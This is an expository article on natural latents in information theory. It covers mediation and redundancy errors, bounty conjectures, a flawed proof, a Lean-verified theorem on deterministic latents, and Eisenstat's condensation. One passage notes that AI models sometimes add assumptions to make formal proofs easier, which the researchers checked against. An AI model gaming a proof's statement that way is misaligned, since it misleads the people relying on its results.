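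Distant chunks of an ideal gas are independent given the temperature because, in the equilibrium distribution, each atom's position and velocity are independent of the others' once the temperature is known. Wentworth and Lorell attribute the independence to chaos. That is a reasonable account of how a real gas loses information about its detailed past, but it doesn't apply to an ideal gas, whose atoms don't collide.

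### The slow part of a Markov chain

Their other physical example uses two moments in time instead of two regions of space. A Markov chain is a process whose next state depends only on its present one. Suppose that over $T$ steps, one component of the state almost certainly stays the same, while the rest becomes nearly independent of the starting state. Wentworth and Lorell expect the conserved component to be an approximate natural latent between the first state and the state $T$ steps later, because it can almost certainly be determined from either state and carries nearly all the information they share.

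Suppose an animal lives in two rooms, each with a left and a right half. At every step it changes halves with probability 1/4 and, independently, changes rooms with probability 1/10,000. All four places are equally likely at the start. The observables are its place at the start and its place $T$ steps later, and the latent is the room it started in.

| Steps, $T$ | Mediation error | Redundancy error given the later place |
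|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 bits | 0.001 bits |
| 10 | Less than 0.000001 bits | 0.01 bits |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 0.08 bits |
| 10,000 | Practically 0 | 0.99 bits |

After one step, the animal's position still depends on which half of the room it started in, and the room alone doesn't account for this. Ten steps are enough to remove that dependence. By 10,000 steps, the animal has changed rooms so often that its current room hardly depends on its starting room, and a constant would be the better latent, with an error of only 0.01 bits. The room is a good natural latent only for intervals that are long compared with the fast movement between halves and short compared with the slow movement between rooms. If the two timescales were not separated, for example because the animal changed rooms as readily as halves, no interval would work.

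### Whether an approximate largest redund always exists

A pair of observables doesn't always have a natural latent, but it always has an exact largest redund, the block label. With any noise, this label is usually constant, even when both observables nearly determine some informative latent. In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 to anyone who could establish that every pair of observables has an approximate largest redund, one that contains nearly everything about the observables that any other approximate redund contains. Unlike a natural latent, such a redund wouldn't have to explain the whole relation between the observables.

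The bounty used the redundancy condition that tolerates noise. A latent $\Gamma$ is an allowed redund if $I(\Gamma;X_1 \mid X_2)$ and $I(\Gamma;X_2 \mid X_1)$ are both at most $\epsilon$. The largest redund, $\Omega$, had to meet three requirements:

- it must itself be an approximate redund;
- the two observables together must nearly determine it;
- once $\Omega$ is known, any allowed redund must give almost no further information about the observables.

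All the errors had to stay within a small constant multiple of $\epsilon$, such as two or three times.

A copy of $X_2$ always meets the third requirement, because an allowed redund by definition has at most $\epsilon$ bits of information about $X_1$ beyond what $X_2$ provides. But the copy isn't a good redund if it contains a lot of information that can't be determined from $X_1$, which it may.

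An early objection in the comments used many independent noisy copies. If $X_1$ is a string of $n$ fair bits and $X_2$ is a copy with each bit flipped with a small probability $q$, then each bit of $X_1$ is an allowed redund at a tolerance of $h(q)$, so $\Omega$ has to contain most of the information in all of them. The commenter expected each bit to add to $\Omega$'s redundancy error, so that the total would grow with $n$ while the tolerance stayed fixed, but hadn't proved that the error per bit couldn't be reduced to zero. The block argument proves this. A bit and its noisy copy form a single block, over which a latent with no redundancy error carries no information. Keeping a fixed amount of information about each bit therefore adds at least a fixed positive amount of error per bit.

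A later commenter posted a counterexample with a preprint. $X_1$ is again a string of $n$ random bits, and $X_2$ is a copy of it that is completely erased with probability $\epsilon$. Each bit is an allowed redund because it is uncertain given $X_2$ only after an erasure, so the average uncertainty is $\epsilon$ bits. $\Omega$ must therefore nearly determine every bit. If $\Omega$ contains the whole string even after an erasure, its redundancy error given $X_2$ is $n\epsilon$.

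$\Omega$ could instead omit the string whenever an erasure occurs. It would then reveal whether there was an erasure, which $X_1$ doesn't, and this adds an error of $h(\epsilon)$ bits. That is about 21 times $\epsilon$ for an erasure probability of one in a million, and about 41 times for one in a trillion. The error exceeds any constant multiple of $\epsilon$ when the string is long enough and erasures are rare enough.

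This rules out the conjecture in the form the bounty asked for. Wentworth and Lorell had said they might pay part of the money for a counterexample, depending on how thoroughly it ruled out similar theorems, but they have not yet given a verdict in the discussion. A weaker theorem could still hold. The person who raised the noisy-copy objection suggested letting the amount of unshared information allowed in a redund grow with the amount of shared information it contains, and the error in the erasure example is indeed small compared with the $n$ bits in the string. Nobody in the discussion has proved such a theorem.

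## Latents that carry noise, and when they can be made deterministic

The redundancy condition in that bounty allowed noise in the latent, as the theory's first version did in 2023. Some useful latents qualify only if noise is allowed. For example, a thousand flips can show that a coin lands heads about 60% of the time, but they can't determine the tenth decimal place of its bias. The exact bias has infinitely many digits, so its entropy stays infinite however many flips someone has seen. It therefore can't be a deterministic natural latent, even though it explains everything two batches of flips have in common.

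The conditions that Wentworth and Lorell set out in 2023 do cover the bias. A latent $\Lambda$ is a stochastic natural latent to within $\epsilon$ if each of these three quantities is at most $\epsilon$ bits:

$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda), \qquad I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2), \qquad I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1).$$

The first is the mediation error, and the other two are the redundancy errors, which are small when someone who has seen one observable would learn little more about the latent from the other. The conditions are symmetric in the three variables, since any two must be nearly independent given the third. Any deterministic natural latent meets them with the same $\epsilon$, because the second observable can't remove more uncertainty about the latent than remains after seeing the first.

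### What survives the noise

These conditions don't limit irrelevant noise, as the pair $(S,C)$ showed, so two stochastic natural latents over the same observables need not determine each other.

They do have to agree in what they reveal about the observables. Let $\Lambda$ be a mediator and let $\Lambda'$ meet the two redundancy conditions. Suppose also, as the 2023 theorem did, that the two latents are independent given the observables. Then

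$$I(\Lambda';X_1,X_2 \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda';X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda';X_2 \mid X_1).$$

The proof follows the deterministic one. The chain rule splits the left side into the information that $\Lambda'$ adds about $X_1$ and the information it adds about $X_2$ given $X_1$. The first part is at most the mediation error plus $I(\Lambda';X_1 \mid X_2)$, and the second is at most $I(\Lambda';X_2 \mid X_1)$. The independence assumption keeps these redundancy terms from growing when $\Lambda$ is also known.

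If two latents are both natural to within $\epsilon$, neither adds more than $3\epsilon$ bits about the observables to what the other provides. Translation between noisy latents covers only their information about the observables, which is why Wentworth and Lorell could promise only a stochastic function in their March 2025 draft.

### A coin's bias and two batches of flips

The estimates here are for Carol's coin, with two batches of 1,000 flips and every bias equally likely. They are not from Wentworth and Lorell, and they use the same normal approximation as the earlier calculation for the median.

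The mediation error is zero, as before. For the redundancy error, suppose Carol has seen one batch and then sees the other. Her evidence about the bias doubles, so the standard deviation of her estimate shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The information gained is the logarithm of that factor:

$$I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) \approx \log_2 \sqrt{2} = 0.5 \text{ bits}.$$

The result doesn't depend on the number of flips. Even with a million flips in each batch, the second batch would add half a bit of information about the bias, because doubling the evidence always improves an estimate by the same factor. Longer batches therefore don't make the bias a more accurate natural latent in absolute terms.

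The information that the batches share grows by half a bit each time the batches double in length. It is about 3.9 bits for batches of 1,000 flips and about 8.9 bits for batches of a million. The two redundancy errors add up to 1 bit in both cases, so relative to the shared information, the fit is fair for the shorter batches and better for the longer ones.

To get a deterministic latent, Carol can round the bias by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and recording only which interval contains the bias. The redundancy errors in this table are the deterministic kind, $H(\Lambda \mid X_1)$ and $H(\Lambda \mid X_2)$, which are equal here.

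| Number of intervals | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error given either batch (bits) | Sum of all three errors (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.88 | 0 | 3.88 |
| 2 | 2.93 | 0.04 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.11 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 1.56 |
| 32 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 2.18 |

With two intervals, either batch nearly always reveals the right one, but the batches still share 2.93 bits that the latent leaves out. With 32 intervals, the latent accounts for almost all of the information the batches share, but one batch often isn't enough to tell neighbouring intervals apart. The sum of the two errors is lowest at about 13 intervals.

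Carol can do better by rounding the proportion of heads in all 2,000 flips instead of the bias. The flips fully determine this proportion, so the latent carries no noise. With 16 intervals, each redundancy error falls to 0.36 bits and the errors sum to about 1.3 bits. The errors for the exact bias summed to 1 bit under the looser conditions, so removing the noise adds about a third of a bit of error for this coin.

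### The conjecture, and why the exact case is easy

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that a deterministic replacement always exists. The proof had to show that if a stochastic natural latent is accurate to within $\epsilon$, some deterministic one is accurate to within a small multiple of $\epsilon$, such as $2\epsilon$ or $3\epsilon$. The bound had to hold for large errors as well as small ones, and go to zero with $\epsilon$. They found the deterministic conditions much cleaner to work with, and the conjecture would let them use those conditions without losing generality.

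A reader of their work illustrated the idea with a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether someone has goose pimples. Suppose that the mirror and the skin are independent given the temperature, and that after observing either one, observing the other would add no information about the temperature. Neither observation reveals the exact temperature. The deterministic replacement would record only whether the temperature is in the range where the mirror fogs. Another reader noticed that this requires the mirror and the skin to change at nearly the same temperature, since otherwise one of them would provide further evidence about the temperature.

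When all three errors are zero, the conjecture is true, and the replacement is the block label from the joint table. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) proves the lemma needed, which is that if a finite-valued variable is independent of each observable given the other, it is independent of both together given their block label. An exact stochastic natural latent is therefore the block label plus noise that carries no further information about the observables. Since the observables are independent given the latent, they must also be independent given the block label.

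This argument does not help once noise has merged the blocks into one, because the lemma does not cover a latent whose redundancy errors are small but nonzero. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* leaves open the related question of whether the lemma has an approximate form when program length replaces entropy.

### A proof that failed

Wentworth and Lorell published their own proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. They claimed a deterministic latent with errors of at most $9\epsilon$. The argument had three steps:

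1. Discard the latent's value and redraw it using only $X_2$, from the distribution $P[\Lambda \mid X_2]$. The new latent has no redundancy error given $X_2$, since it depends on $X_1$ only through $X_2$. An earlier lemma was supposed to ensure that the other errors grow by no more than a constant factor.
2. Improve this latent until it is Pareto optimal, so that no change can reduce one of the three errors without increasing another. Calculus then gives a surprising result. Any two values of the latent that can occur with the same value of $X_2$ must lead to identical predictions about $X_1$.
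3. Merge all such values, which makes none of the errors worse. Afterwards each value of $X_2$ occurs with just one value of the latent, so the latent is a function of $X_2$.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen had planned to try for the bounty themselves. When the proof appeared, they decided to work through it and improve the constant. After about 20 hours, they found that the lemma in the first step was false. Its proof shrank most of the probabilities towards zero, then approximated the KL divergence by the first terms of a Taylor series. That approximation requires the ratio of the two probabilities being compared to be close to 1, and shrinking both by the same factor does not change their ratio.

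Harwood and Gillen also had numerical counterexamples, with an error more than ten times the original. They had at first blamed rounding in their code, and Wentworth and Lorell had dismissed similar cases for the same reason. Higher-precision calculations confirmed the counterexamples, and stronger versions showed that no constant multiple of the original error can serve as a general bound.

Two alarms that are nearly always silent are enough to show the problem. With a tiny probability $b$ both sound, and with the same probability only the second does. Let the latent $\Lambda$ be a copy of the first alarm, $X_1$, and let $X_2$ be the second alarm. The latent's only error is $I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2)$. The second alarm sounds with probability $2b$, and when it does, the first is equally likely to have sounded or not, so this error is $2b$ bits.

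We now redraw the latent from the second alarm alone. Whenever that alarm sounds, a coin toss decides whether the latent's value is "sounded" or "silent". Sometimes the value is "sounded" even though the first alarm was silent. Someone who knew only that the first alarm was silent would be almost certain that the second was too, and would learn from the latent's value that it wasn't. With $b = 2^{-100}$, this happens with probability about $b/2$ and provides about 100 bits of information. The new latent's error given $X_1$ is therefore about $50b$, 25 times the old error, and this factor grows as the alarms become rarer.

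The alarms don't refute the conjecture, because the original copy of $X_1$ was already deterministic and accurate. They only block the first step of the proof. Wentworth and Lorell nevertheless thought there was a more than 80% chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory. They proved a weaker lemma but could not repair the whole proof with it. The lemma bounds how far the original distribution diverges from one in which the latent has been redrawn from each observable in turn. The bound is the sum of the two redundancy errors.

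### How much noise can help

Harwood and Gillen suspected that the conjecture was true even though the proof was wrong, and they looked for the distributions that would test it most severely. For each joint distribution, their program searched for the latent with the lowest sum of stochastic errors and the latent with the lowest sum of deterministic errors. In January 2026, they reported that for pairs of bits, the deterministic sum was never more than about 1.82 times the stochastic sum. For observables with three values each, the largest ratios clustered around 1.79. They trusted the results less for larger probability tables, because the program often got stuck on latents that were only locally optimal.

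The previous section showed that for two fair bits that disagree 11% of the time, the errors of any function of the bits sum to at least 0.50 bits. A noisy latent can reduce this total to 0.275 bits, a ratio of 1.82. When the bits agree, the latent equals their common value 95% of the time and the opposite value 5% of the time. When they disagree, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Its mediation error is 0.07 bits, and each redundancy error is about 0.10 bits.

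Noise helps because a function must have a definite value for each combination of bits. When the bits disagree, either value makes the latent depend heavily on one bit that the other doesn't reveal. Tossing a coin in those cases avoids the choice, and occasional errors in the other cases make the coin tosses less noticeable. The advantage disappears when the bits are only weakly related. Once they disagree at least a quarter of the time, the best noisy latent Harwood and Gillen found was a constant.

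Noise also helps when the latent must mediate exactly, because it lets the latent carry less information. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* considers the case where Wyner's mediator must be a function of the two observables. For the same pair of bits, the least informative noisy mediator carries 0.86 bits about them. Any function that mediates exactly carries at least 1 bit, because the two bits are independent given its value only if that value determines at least one of them.

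Alfred and Jeremy came close to a complete proof for fair bits. They found a formula for the best noisy latent at each level of correlation and showed that any small change to that latent increases the total error, but they didn't show this for large changes. For the general case, they needed a lower bound on the errors of all noisy latents but failed to derive one. They suggested that an automated theorem prover might settle the question in the next year or two.

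### The machine-checked proof

About seven months later, on 11 August 2026, Lorell announced a proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. He had spent roughly a month trying different ways to get AI models to produce one.

The theorem is that there is a constant $C$ with the following property. For every joint distribution of two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic function of the observables, $\Gamma = f(X_1,X_2)$, satisfies

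$$I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X_1) + H(\Gamma \mid X_2) \;\le\; C\,\big[\,I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + I(\Lambda;X_1 \mid X_2) + I(\Lambda;X_2 \mid X_1)\,\big]$$

for every latent $\Lambda$. The same $C$ works however many values the observables have. One $\Gamma$ also works against all latents at once, so nobody has to know which noisy latent they are replacing. Lorell's first value for $C$ was 1771.

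The theorem compares sums of errors, while the bounty problem was stated for each error separately. If a latent's three stochastic errors are each at most $\epsilon$, their sum is at most $3\epsilon$, so each deterministic error of $\Gamma$ is at most $3C\epsilon$.

The earlier inequality relates $\Gamma$ to Alice's noisy latent, which the theorem alone does not do. If her latent's three errors sum to $s$, then $\Gamma$ has a mediation error of at most $Cs$, so her latent can add at most $(C+1)s$ bits about the observables to what $\Gamma$ provides. When $s$ is small enough, $\Gamma$ keeps nearly all of her latent's information about the observables and drops the noise.

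Lorell called the argument "not suitable for even impolite human company" and didn't write it out in prose, so confidence in it depends on the software. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

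A kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement is the one its author intended, and AI models sometimes add assumptions that make a proof easier. But another researcher had already written the conjecture in Lean by hand, without seeing Lorell's version, and then derived that statement from Lorell's proof. The same researcher ran the result through a checker designed to resist deliberate cheating. Others read the definitions and found that they matched the conjecture. These checks make an error in the original theorem unlikely.

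The proof is much less useful for understanding. It doesn't give a usable way to construct $\Gamma$, and the argument is so convoluted that no one has drawn a lesson from it yet. Lorell has said he would very much like a constructive proof. Gillen, Harwood and others had tried rounding the latent, clustering its values and clustering the observables, and it remains unclear which of these ideas, if any, the proof supports.

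### From 1771 to 96

Contributors soon lowered the constant, mostly with the help of AI models. One used Anthropic's Claude Fable to reach 698, and a later change to Lorell's public code reduced it to 96. A commenter posted an audit of the 698 version by Claude Opus 5, which rebuilt the proof from a clean copy and found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Opus also found that the main theorem in the code still used 1771, so the 698 bound belonged to a separate statement. Another contributor has since proved similar bounds for more than two observables.

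The true constant is probably far lower than 96. Lorell's numerical experiments repeatedly gave about 1.84, close to Harwood and Gillen's ratio. A contributor then posted a calculation that puts the constant at 1.948 or more. The best possible constant therefore appears to lie between 1.95 and 96, and Lorell guesses it is between 2 and 5. He expects a proof near the true value to be more informative than the present one, since a very loose bound can come from steps that have little to do with why the result holds.

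The size of $C$ matters because a constant latent is always available, and in the original flower field its total error is only 1 bit. With $C = 96$, the theorem guarantees something better only if a noisy latent's errors sum to less than

$$\frac{1}{96} \approx 0.01 \text{ bits}.$$

With $C = 2$, half a bit would be enough.

Carol's coin shows how far the theorem's guarantee can be from what is achievable. The exact bias has errors that sum to 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most 96 bits. But a constant latent, which ignores the relation between the batches, has an error of only 3.9 bits, and rounding the proportion of heads gives an error of about 1.3 bits. The shared information grows so slowly that each batch would need about $10^{58}$ flips before the guarantee improved on a constant latent. If the constant in the theorem were 2, the guarantee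 would already be useful at 1,000 flips.

The theorem is more useful when the noisy latent's errors become very small while the amount of shared information stays the same. Any fixed multiple of those errors then becomes small too, so even a factor of 1771 is enough to show that a deterministic latent exists in the limit. This settles the question of principle that Wentworth and Lorell raised. For a real dataset with errors of a tenth of a bit, it is better to search for a deterministic latent directly and measure its errors.

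### Why the theorem adds the errors together

One of the contributors disliked the use of a sum because it lets $\Gamma$ have a larger mediation error than the noisy latent in exchange for smaller redundancy errors. He would have preferred a theorem in which $\Gamma$ mediates at least as well as the noisy latent and its redundancy errors are at most a constant multiple of the noisy latent's.

That version is false. Take two fair bits that disagree 1% of the time, so that they share 0.92 bits and each leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other. Let the noisy latent be a copy of $X_1$ with probability 1/100 and a blank the rest of the time. Its errors follow directly:

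- The mediation error is 99% of 0.92 bits, or 0.91, because the blank explains nothing.
- The redundancy error given $X_2$ is 1% of 0.08 bits, or 0.0008.
- The redundancy error given $X_1$ is zero.

A constant latent has a mediation error of 0.92 bits, slightly more than the noisy latent's 0.91. Every other function of the two bits has redundancy errors totaling at least 0.08 bits, 100 times the noisy latent's total. If the noisy latent copied $X_1$ only one time in a million, this ratio would be a million.

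The noisy latent has an advantage because it is informative only some of the time. It can lie anywhere between a constant and a full copy, whereas the functions of two bits offer only a few fixed options. The failure depends on requiring that $\Gamma$ have no larger a mediation error than the noisy latent. If its mediation error may be even 0.01 bits larger, the constant qualifies in this example and has no redundancy error. Using the sum of the two errors avoids the problem because a smaller redundancy error can then offset a larger mediation error.

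### What translation needs from this result

The translatability theorem does not depend on the conjecture, because it concerns latents that already meet the deterministic conditions. Wentworth and Lorell finished the paper containing the theorem in September 2025, about two weeks after they announced the flawed proof. That proof had encouraged them to give up stochastic latents, but its flaw did not affect the theorem. For a year, it was unclear how often the theorem would apply, since someone might have had a good noisy latent and no good deterministic one.

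The Lean proof allows Alice to start from a noisy latent. If its errors sum to $s$, she can replace it with $\Gamma$, whose redundancy errors sum to at most $Cs$. For any mediator that Bob uses,

$$H(\Gamma \mid \Lambda^B) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda^B) + Cs.$$

If Bob's mediation error and $Cs$ are both small, his latent then nearly determines $\Gamma$. Alice can translate only $\Gamma$, not the latent she began with. In the coin example, she and Bob can agree on roughly how often the coin lands heads, but neither can expect to recover the later digits of the other's value for the bias.

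## More than two observables and more than one latent

So far Alice and Bob have divided their data into two parts, and one latent has had to account for the relation between them. Suppose Alice now measures leaves in the flower field too. Within each species, the taller plants have longer leaves, and leaf length also depends on a new coin toss, $D$, that affects nothing else. Each combination of tosses gives a different leaf length, so the observables are

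$$X_1 = (S, A), \qquad X_2 = (S, B), \qquad X_3 = (S, A, D).$$

All three observables reveal the species, but only height and leaves reveal $A$, which is now a kind of vigour that makes a plant large for its species.

### Strong and weak redundancy

The mediation condition carries over directly: all $n$ observables must be independent given $\Lambda$. The mediation error becomes

$$\sum_i H(X_i \mid \Lambda) - H(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda),$$

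which for two observables is the familiar $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.

Redundancy splits into two conditions. Write $X_{\bar i}$ for all the observables except $X_i$.

- **Strong redundancy:** $H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon$ for every $i$, so any one observable nearly determines the latent.
- **Weak redundancy:** $H(\Lambda \mid X_{\bar i}) \le \epsilon$ for every $i$, so the latent survives the loss of any one observable.

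With two observables, the strong and weak conditions are the same, because leaving out one observable leaves only the other. With three or more, the strong condition implies the weak one but not vice versa. Wentworth and Lorell's first posts used the weak condition, and *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* introduced the strong one.

In the field with leaves, species is strongly redundant but doesn't mediate, because height and leaves still share 1 bit, the vigour, given the species. The pair $(S,A)$ mediates but is only weakly redundant. Colour alone reveals nothing about vigour, but any two of the three observables include height or leaves, either of which reveals it. So this field has a weak natural latent of 2 bits and no strong one.

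No exact strong natural latent exists here. A strong natural latent over the whole set would also be natural over each pair of observables, and the entropy of a natural latent over a pair equals the pair's mutual information. All pairs would therefore have to share the same amount of information, but height and colour share 1 bit, while height and leaves share 2.

When strong redundancy holds, the two-observable bound (a mediation error plus two redundancy errors) applies to any pair of observables. Adding observables never loosens the bound, because Alice can choose whichever pair gives the smallest total. A thousand observables can be split into 500 pairs whose mediation errors add up to no more than the mediation error for the whole set, so at least one pair has a mediation error of at most 1/500 of the whole set's.

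### Why a thousand rolls become two halves

Under weak redundancy, a mediator still determines a redund, but the proof needs every observable. In the exact case, the observables are independent once we fix a value of $\Lambda$, so we can move from any possible combination of their values to any other by changing one observable at a time, without passing through an impossible combination. No step changes $\Lambda'$, because the $n-1$ observables that stay fixed determine it. So $\Lambda'$ has only one value for each value of $\Lambda$.

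In the approximate case, each of the $n$ steps can introduce an error. If $\Lambda$ mediates exactly, the bound is

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} H(\Lambda' \mid X_{\bar i}).$$

An inexact mediator adds up to $n-1$ times its own mediation error.

In the standard example of a die with an unknown bias, any 999 of 1,000 rolls give nearly the same estimate of the bias, which is weak redundancy. But Wentworth and Lorell call the resulting bound "quite poor" because it scales with the number of rolls. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one observable and the second 500 as the other, and expect this kind of grouping to help in most cases with many observables.

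Carol's coin shows how much it can help. Suppose she flips it 1,001 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand, and $\Lambda'$ records whether heads or tails came up more often. Leaving out one flip makes $\Lambda'$ uncertain only if the other 1,000 are split 500 to 500, which has probability 1/1,001. The missing flip then decides the majority, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Each redundancy error is therefore 1/1,001 of a bit, and the 1,001 errors add up to a bound of exactly 1 bit. That is the entire entropy of $\Lambda'$, so the bound rules nothing out, and the same is true for any odd number of flips.

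With two batches of about 500 flips, knowing either batch alone leaves about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about the overall majority, by the same normal approximation. The bound falls to 0.08 bits, while the true uncertainty for someone who knows the bias is 0.04 bits.

Grouping observables can hide some of what they have in common, because a latent then has to explain only the relation between the groups. Rolls of a single die lose nothing this way, since the bias is all they have in common. In the flower field, if Alice groups height with leaves and compares them with colour, the natural latent is the species alone. Vigour drops out because only observables within one group share it. If she groups height with colour instead, the natural latent is species and vigour together, $(S,A)$. The theorem permits any such division, and johnswentworth stated it for an arbitrary subset of the observables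 and the remaining ones.

### What Alice needs against every Bob

With two observables, Alice's latent had to be a redund because Bob might use $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his own latent. With three, Bob has fewer choices. In the field with leaves, he can't use colour class, since it doesn't mediate when height and leaves are still correlated through vigour. He can always use $X_{\bar i}$, which is all the observables except $X_i$. Given those, only $X_i$ can still vary, so no correlation between observables remains.

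For translation to be guaranteed from every Bob whose latent mediates between all $n$ observables, Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_{\bar i}$ for each $i$. This condition is weak redundancy, and the theorem above shows that it is also sufficient. In the approximate case, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given Bob's worst exact mediator lies between the largest weak redundancy error and the sum of all $n$ errors. These bounds differ by at most a factor of two with two observables, but by up to a factor of $n$ in general, so with more observables Alice's errors are a less reliable guide to how badly translation might go.

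Strong redundancy guarantees that Alice can recover her latent from a wider range of latents that Bob might use. Suppose she knows that Bob's latent mediates between some pair of observables, but not which pair. He could then use any single observable as his latent, so by the two-observable theorem strong redundancy is both necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. In the flower field, she can count on recovering the species even if Bob's latent mediates only between colour and leaves, or only between height and colour. She can count on recovering the vigour only if his latent mediates between height and leaves.

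For two observables, Lorell's machine-checked proof showed that a good noisy latent always has a deterministic replacement. In August 2026 a contributor to that project, working mainly with GPT-5.6, extended the result in Lean to any number of observables. Like the original, the theorem bounds the sum of the errors, but its constant depends on the number of observables. The first version covered weak redundancy, although the contributor had meant to prove the strong case. The code now covers both, along with the conditions in between, where a latent must be recoverable after the removal of some number of observables between one and $n-1$.

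### A secret that no single share reveals

Weak redundancy can hold even when no observable on its own reveals anything about the latent. Cryptographers arrange this on purpose when they divide a secret among several people so that no one person can read it. Let $s$ be a secret number from 0 to 4 and $r$ a random number from 0 to 4, with all 25 pairs equally likely. Three people receive the shares

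$$X_i = s + r\,i \pmod 5, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3.$$

If $s = 2$ and $r = 4$, the shares are 1, 0 and 4. Subtracting the first share from the second gives $r = -1$, which is 4 modulo 5, and then $s = 1 - 4$, which is 2 modulo 5. The first and third shares differ by $2r$, which also determines $r$ because every non-zero number has an inverse modulo 5. So any two shares determine both $s$ and $r$, but one share alone leaves all five values of $s$ equally likely.

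The pair $(s,r)$ is a weak natural latent with no errors. It determines all three shares, so they are trivially independent given the pair, and any two shares determine the pair. Its entropy is $\log_2 25$, or about 4.64 bits.

No strong natural latent exists here. Any two shares are independent, and a variable that can be computed from either of two independent variables must be constant. But a constant has a mediation error of $3 \times 2.32 - 4.64 = 2.32$ bits. Allowing small errors doesn't change this result. A strong redund with errors of at most $\epsilon$ bits would have at most $2\epsilon$ bits of entropy here, so it could lower the mediation error by at most $4\epsilon$ bits. For the mediation error to be at most $\epsilon$ too, $\epsilon$ would have to be at least 0.46 bits.

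The secret alone mediates worse than a constant does. Given $s$, any one share determines $r$ and therefore the other two shares, so the mediation error rises to 4.64 bits.

Grouping fails here too. If someone combines the first two shares and compares them with the third, the natural latent is the third share, since the first two determine it. People who single out the first or second share instead get that share as their natural latent, and any two of the three latents are independent. Daniel C has pointed out that the sets of observables that suffice to determine a latent can overlap. Each pair of shares is such a set, and the pairs overlap, so dividing the shares into separate groups splits some of the pairs.

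This example also makes weak natural latents look less like concepts. The pair $(s,r)$ is equivalent to the complete data, since it determines every share and the shares determine it. In the flower field, the weak natural latent combines species and vigour, which most people would want to treat separately.

### One latent for each set of observables

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, set out in a 2025 paper, keeps such concepts apart by giving a latent to each non-empty set of observables. The set is the latent's scope. In the flower field, the latent with scope $\{1,2,3\}$ is the species, the one with scope $\{1,3\}$ is the vigour, and the tosses $B$ and $D$ have scopes $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$. The other three latents are constants. The theory requires only that the latents whose scope includes an observable together determine it.

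*Condensation*, a review of Eisenstat's paper, uses the example of clerks at an information desk to explain how to compare arrangements. The clerks keep their answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with at least one matching tag. A good set of notebooks keeps the total text the clerk fetches small, whatever the visitor asks. Ordinary compression may shorten the whole library, but the clerk then has to unpack all of it to answer anything. *Condensation and Relevance* calls the property that condensation aims for "local relevance", because typical questions require only a small part of the information.

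In the flower field, a question is a set of observables someone wants to know. The table shows how many bits to fetch under three arrangements.

| Question | Least possible | Filed by scope | Each observable in its own notebook | Everything in one notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Colour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Height and colour | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Height and leaves | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
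| All three | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

Separate notebooks repeat shared information, so the clerk fetches the species twice for a question about height and colour. Putting everything in a single notebook avoids this repetition, but the notebook is far too long for simple questions. A concept with the wrong scope also makes the clerk fetch more than necessary. *Elementary Condensation* gives an example with three words that share a topic, either animals or tools, and each word is one of two possibilities within that topic. If the topic is filed under only the second and third words, the first word's notebook has to repeat it, so a question about the first two words takes 4 bits instead of 3.

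Eisenstat's conditioned score makes this exact. Let $Y_U$ be the latent with scope $U$, let $Y_{\supsetneq U}$ be all the latents whose scopes strictly contain $U$, and let $W$ be the set of observables in a question. The score is

$$\chi(W) = \sum_{U \cap W \ne \emptyset} H(Y_U \mid Y_{\supsetneq U}).$$

The conditioning is there because a clerk who fetches one notebook also fetches every notebook that has all of its tags and more. For example, a notebook might give the plant's height in centimetres, which has 2 bits of entropy. It adds only 1 bit for someone who already has the species notebook, so the score counts 1 bit. Eisenstat also defines a simple score without the conditioning, which would count 2 bits.

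Since the notebooks have to answer the question, $\chi(W)$ can never be less than $H(X_W)$, the entropy of the observables in it. A condensation is perfect if the two are equal for every possible question, in which case it doesn't matter which questions are common. Eisenstat proved that this happens exactly when two conditions hold alongside the rule that the latents determine the observables:

- Every observable in a latent's scope determines that latent on its own.
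- Each latent depends on the others only through those with larger scopes, as in a Bayes net with arrows from every scope to its subsets.

The first condition is strong redundancy applied within each scope instead of across all the data. Vigour fails strong redundancy over the three observables but meets this condition, because height and leaves each determine it and colour is outside its scope.

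### Agreement at and above a scope

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same observables, with latents $Y$ and $Z$. Eisenstat's agreement theorem states that for every scope $U$, all of Alice's latents with scope $U$ or larger are together a function of Bob's latents with scope $U$ or larger, and vice versa.

For a scope of two observables, this follows from the theorem that a mediator determines a redund. If the two observables are height and leaves, each determines all of Alice's latents whose scope includes both, so together those latents are a redund. The Bayes net condition makes height and leaves independent given Bob's latents whose scope includes both, so his latents are a mediator. The result extends to larger scopes by adding one observable at a time. Anything that both observables in a pair determine is a function of Bob's latents whose scope includes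 that pair. If a third observable also determines it, the same argument shows that it depends only on those of his latents whose scope includes all three.

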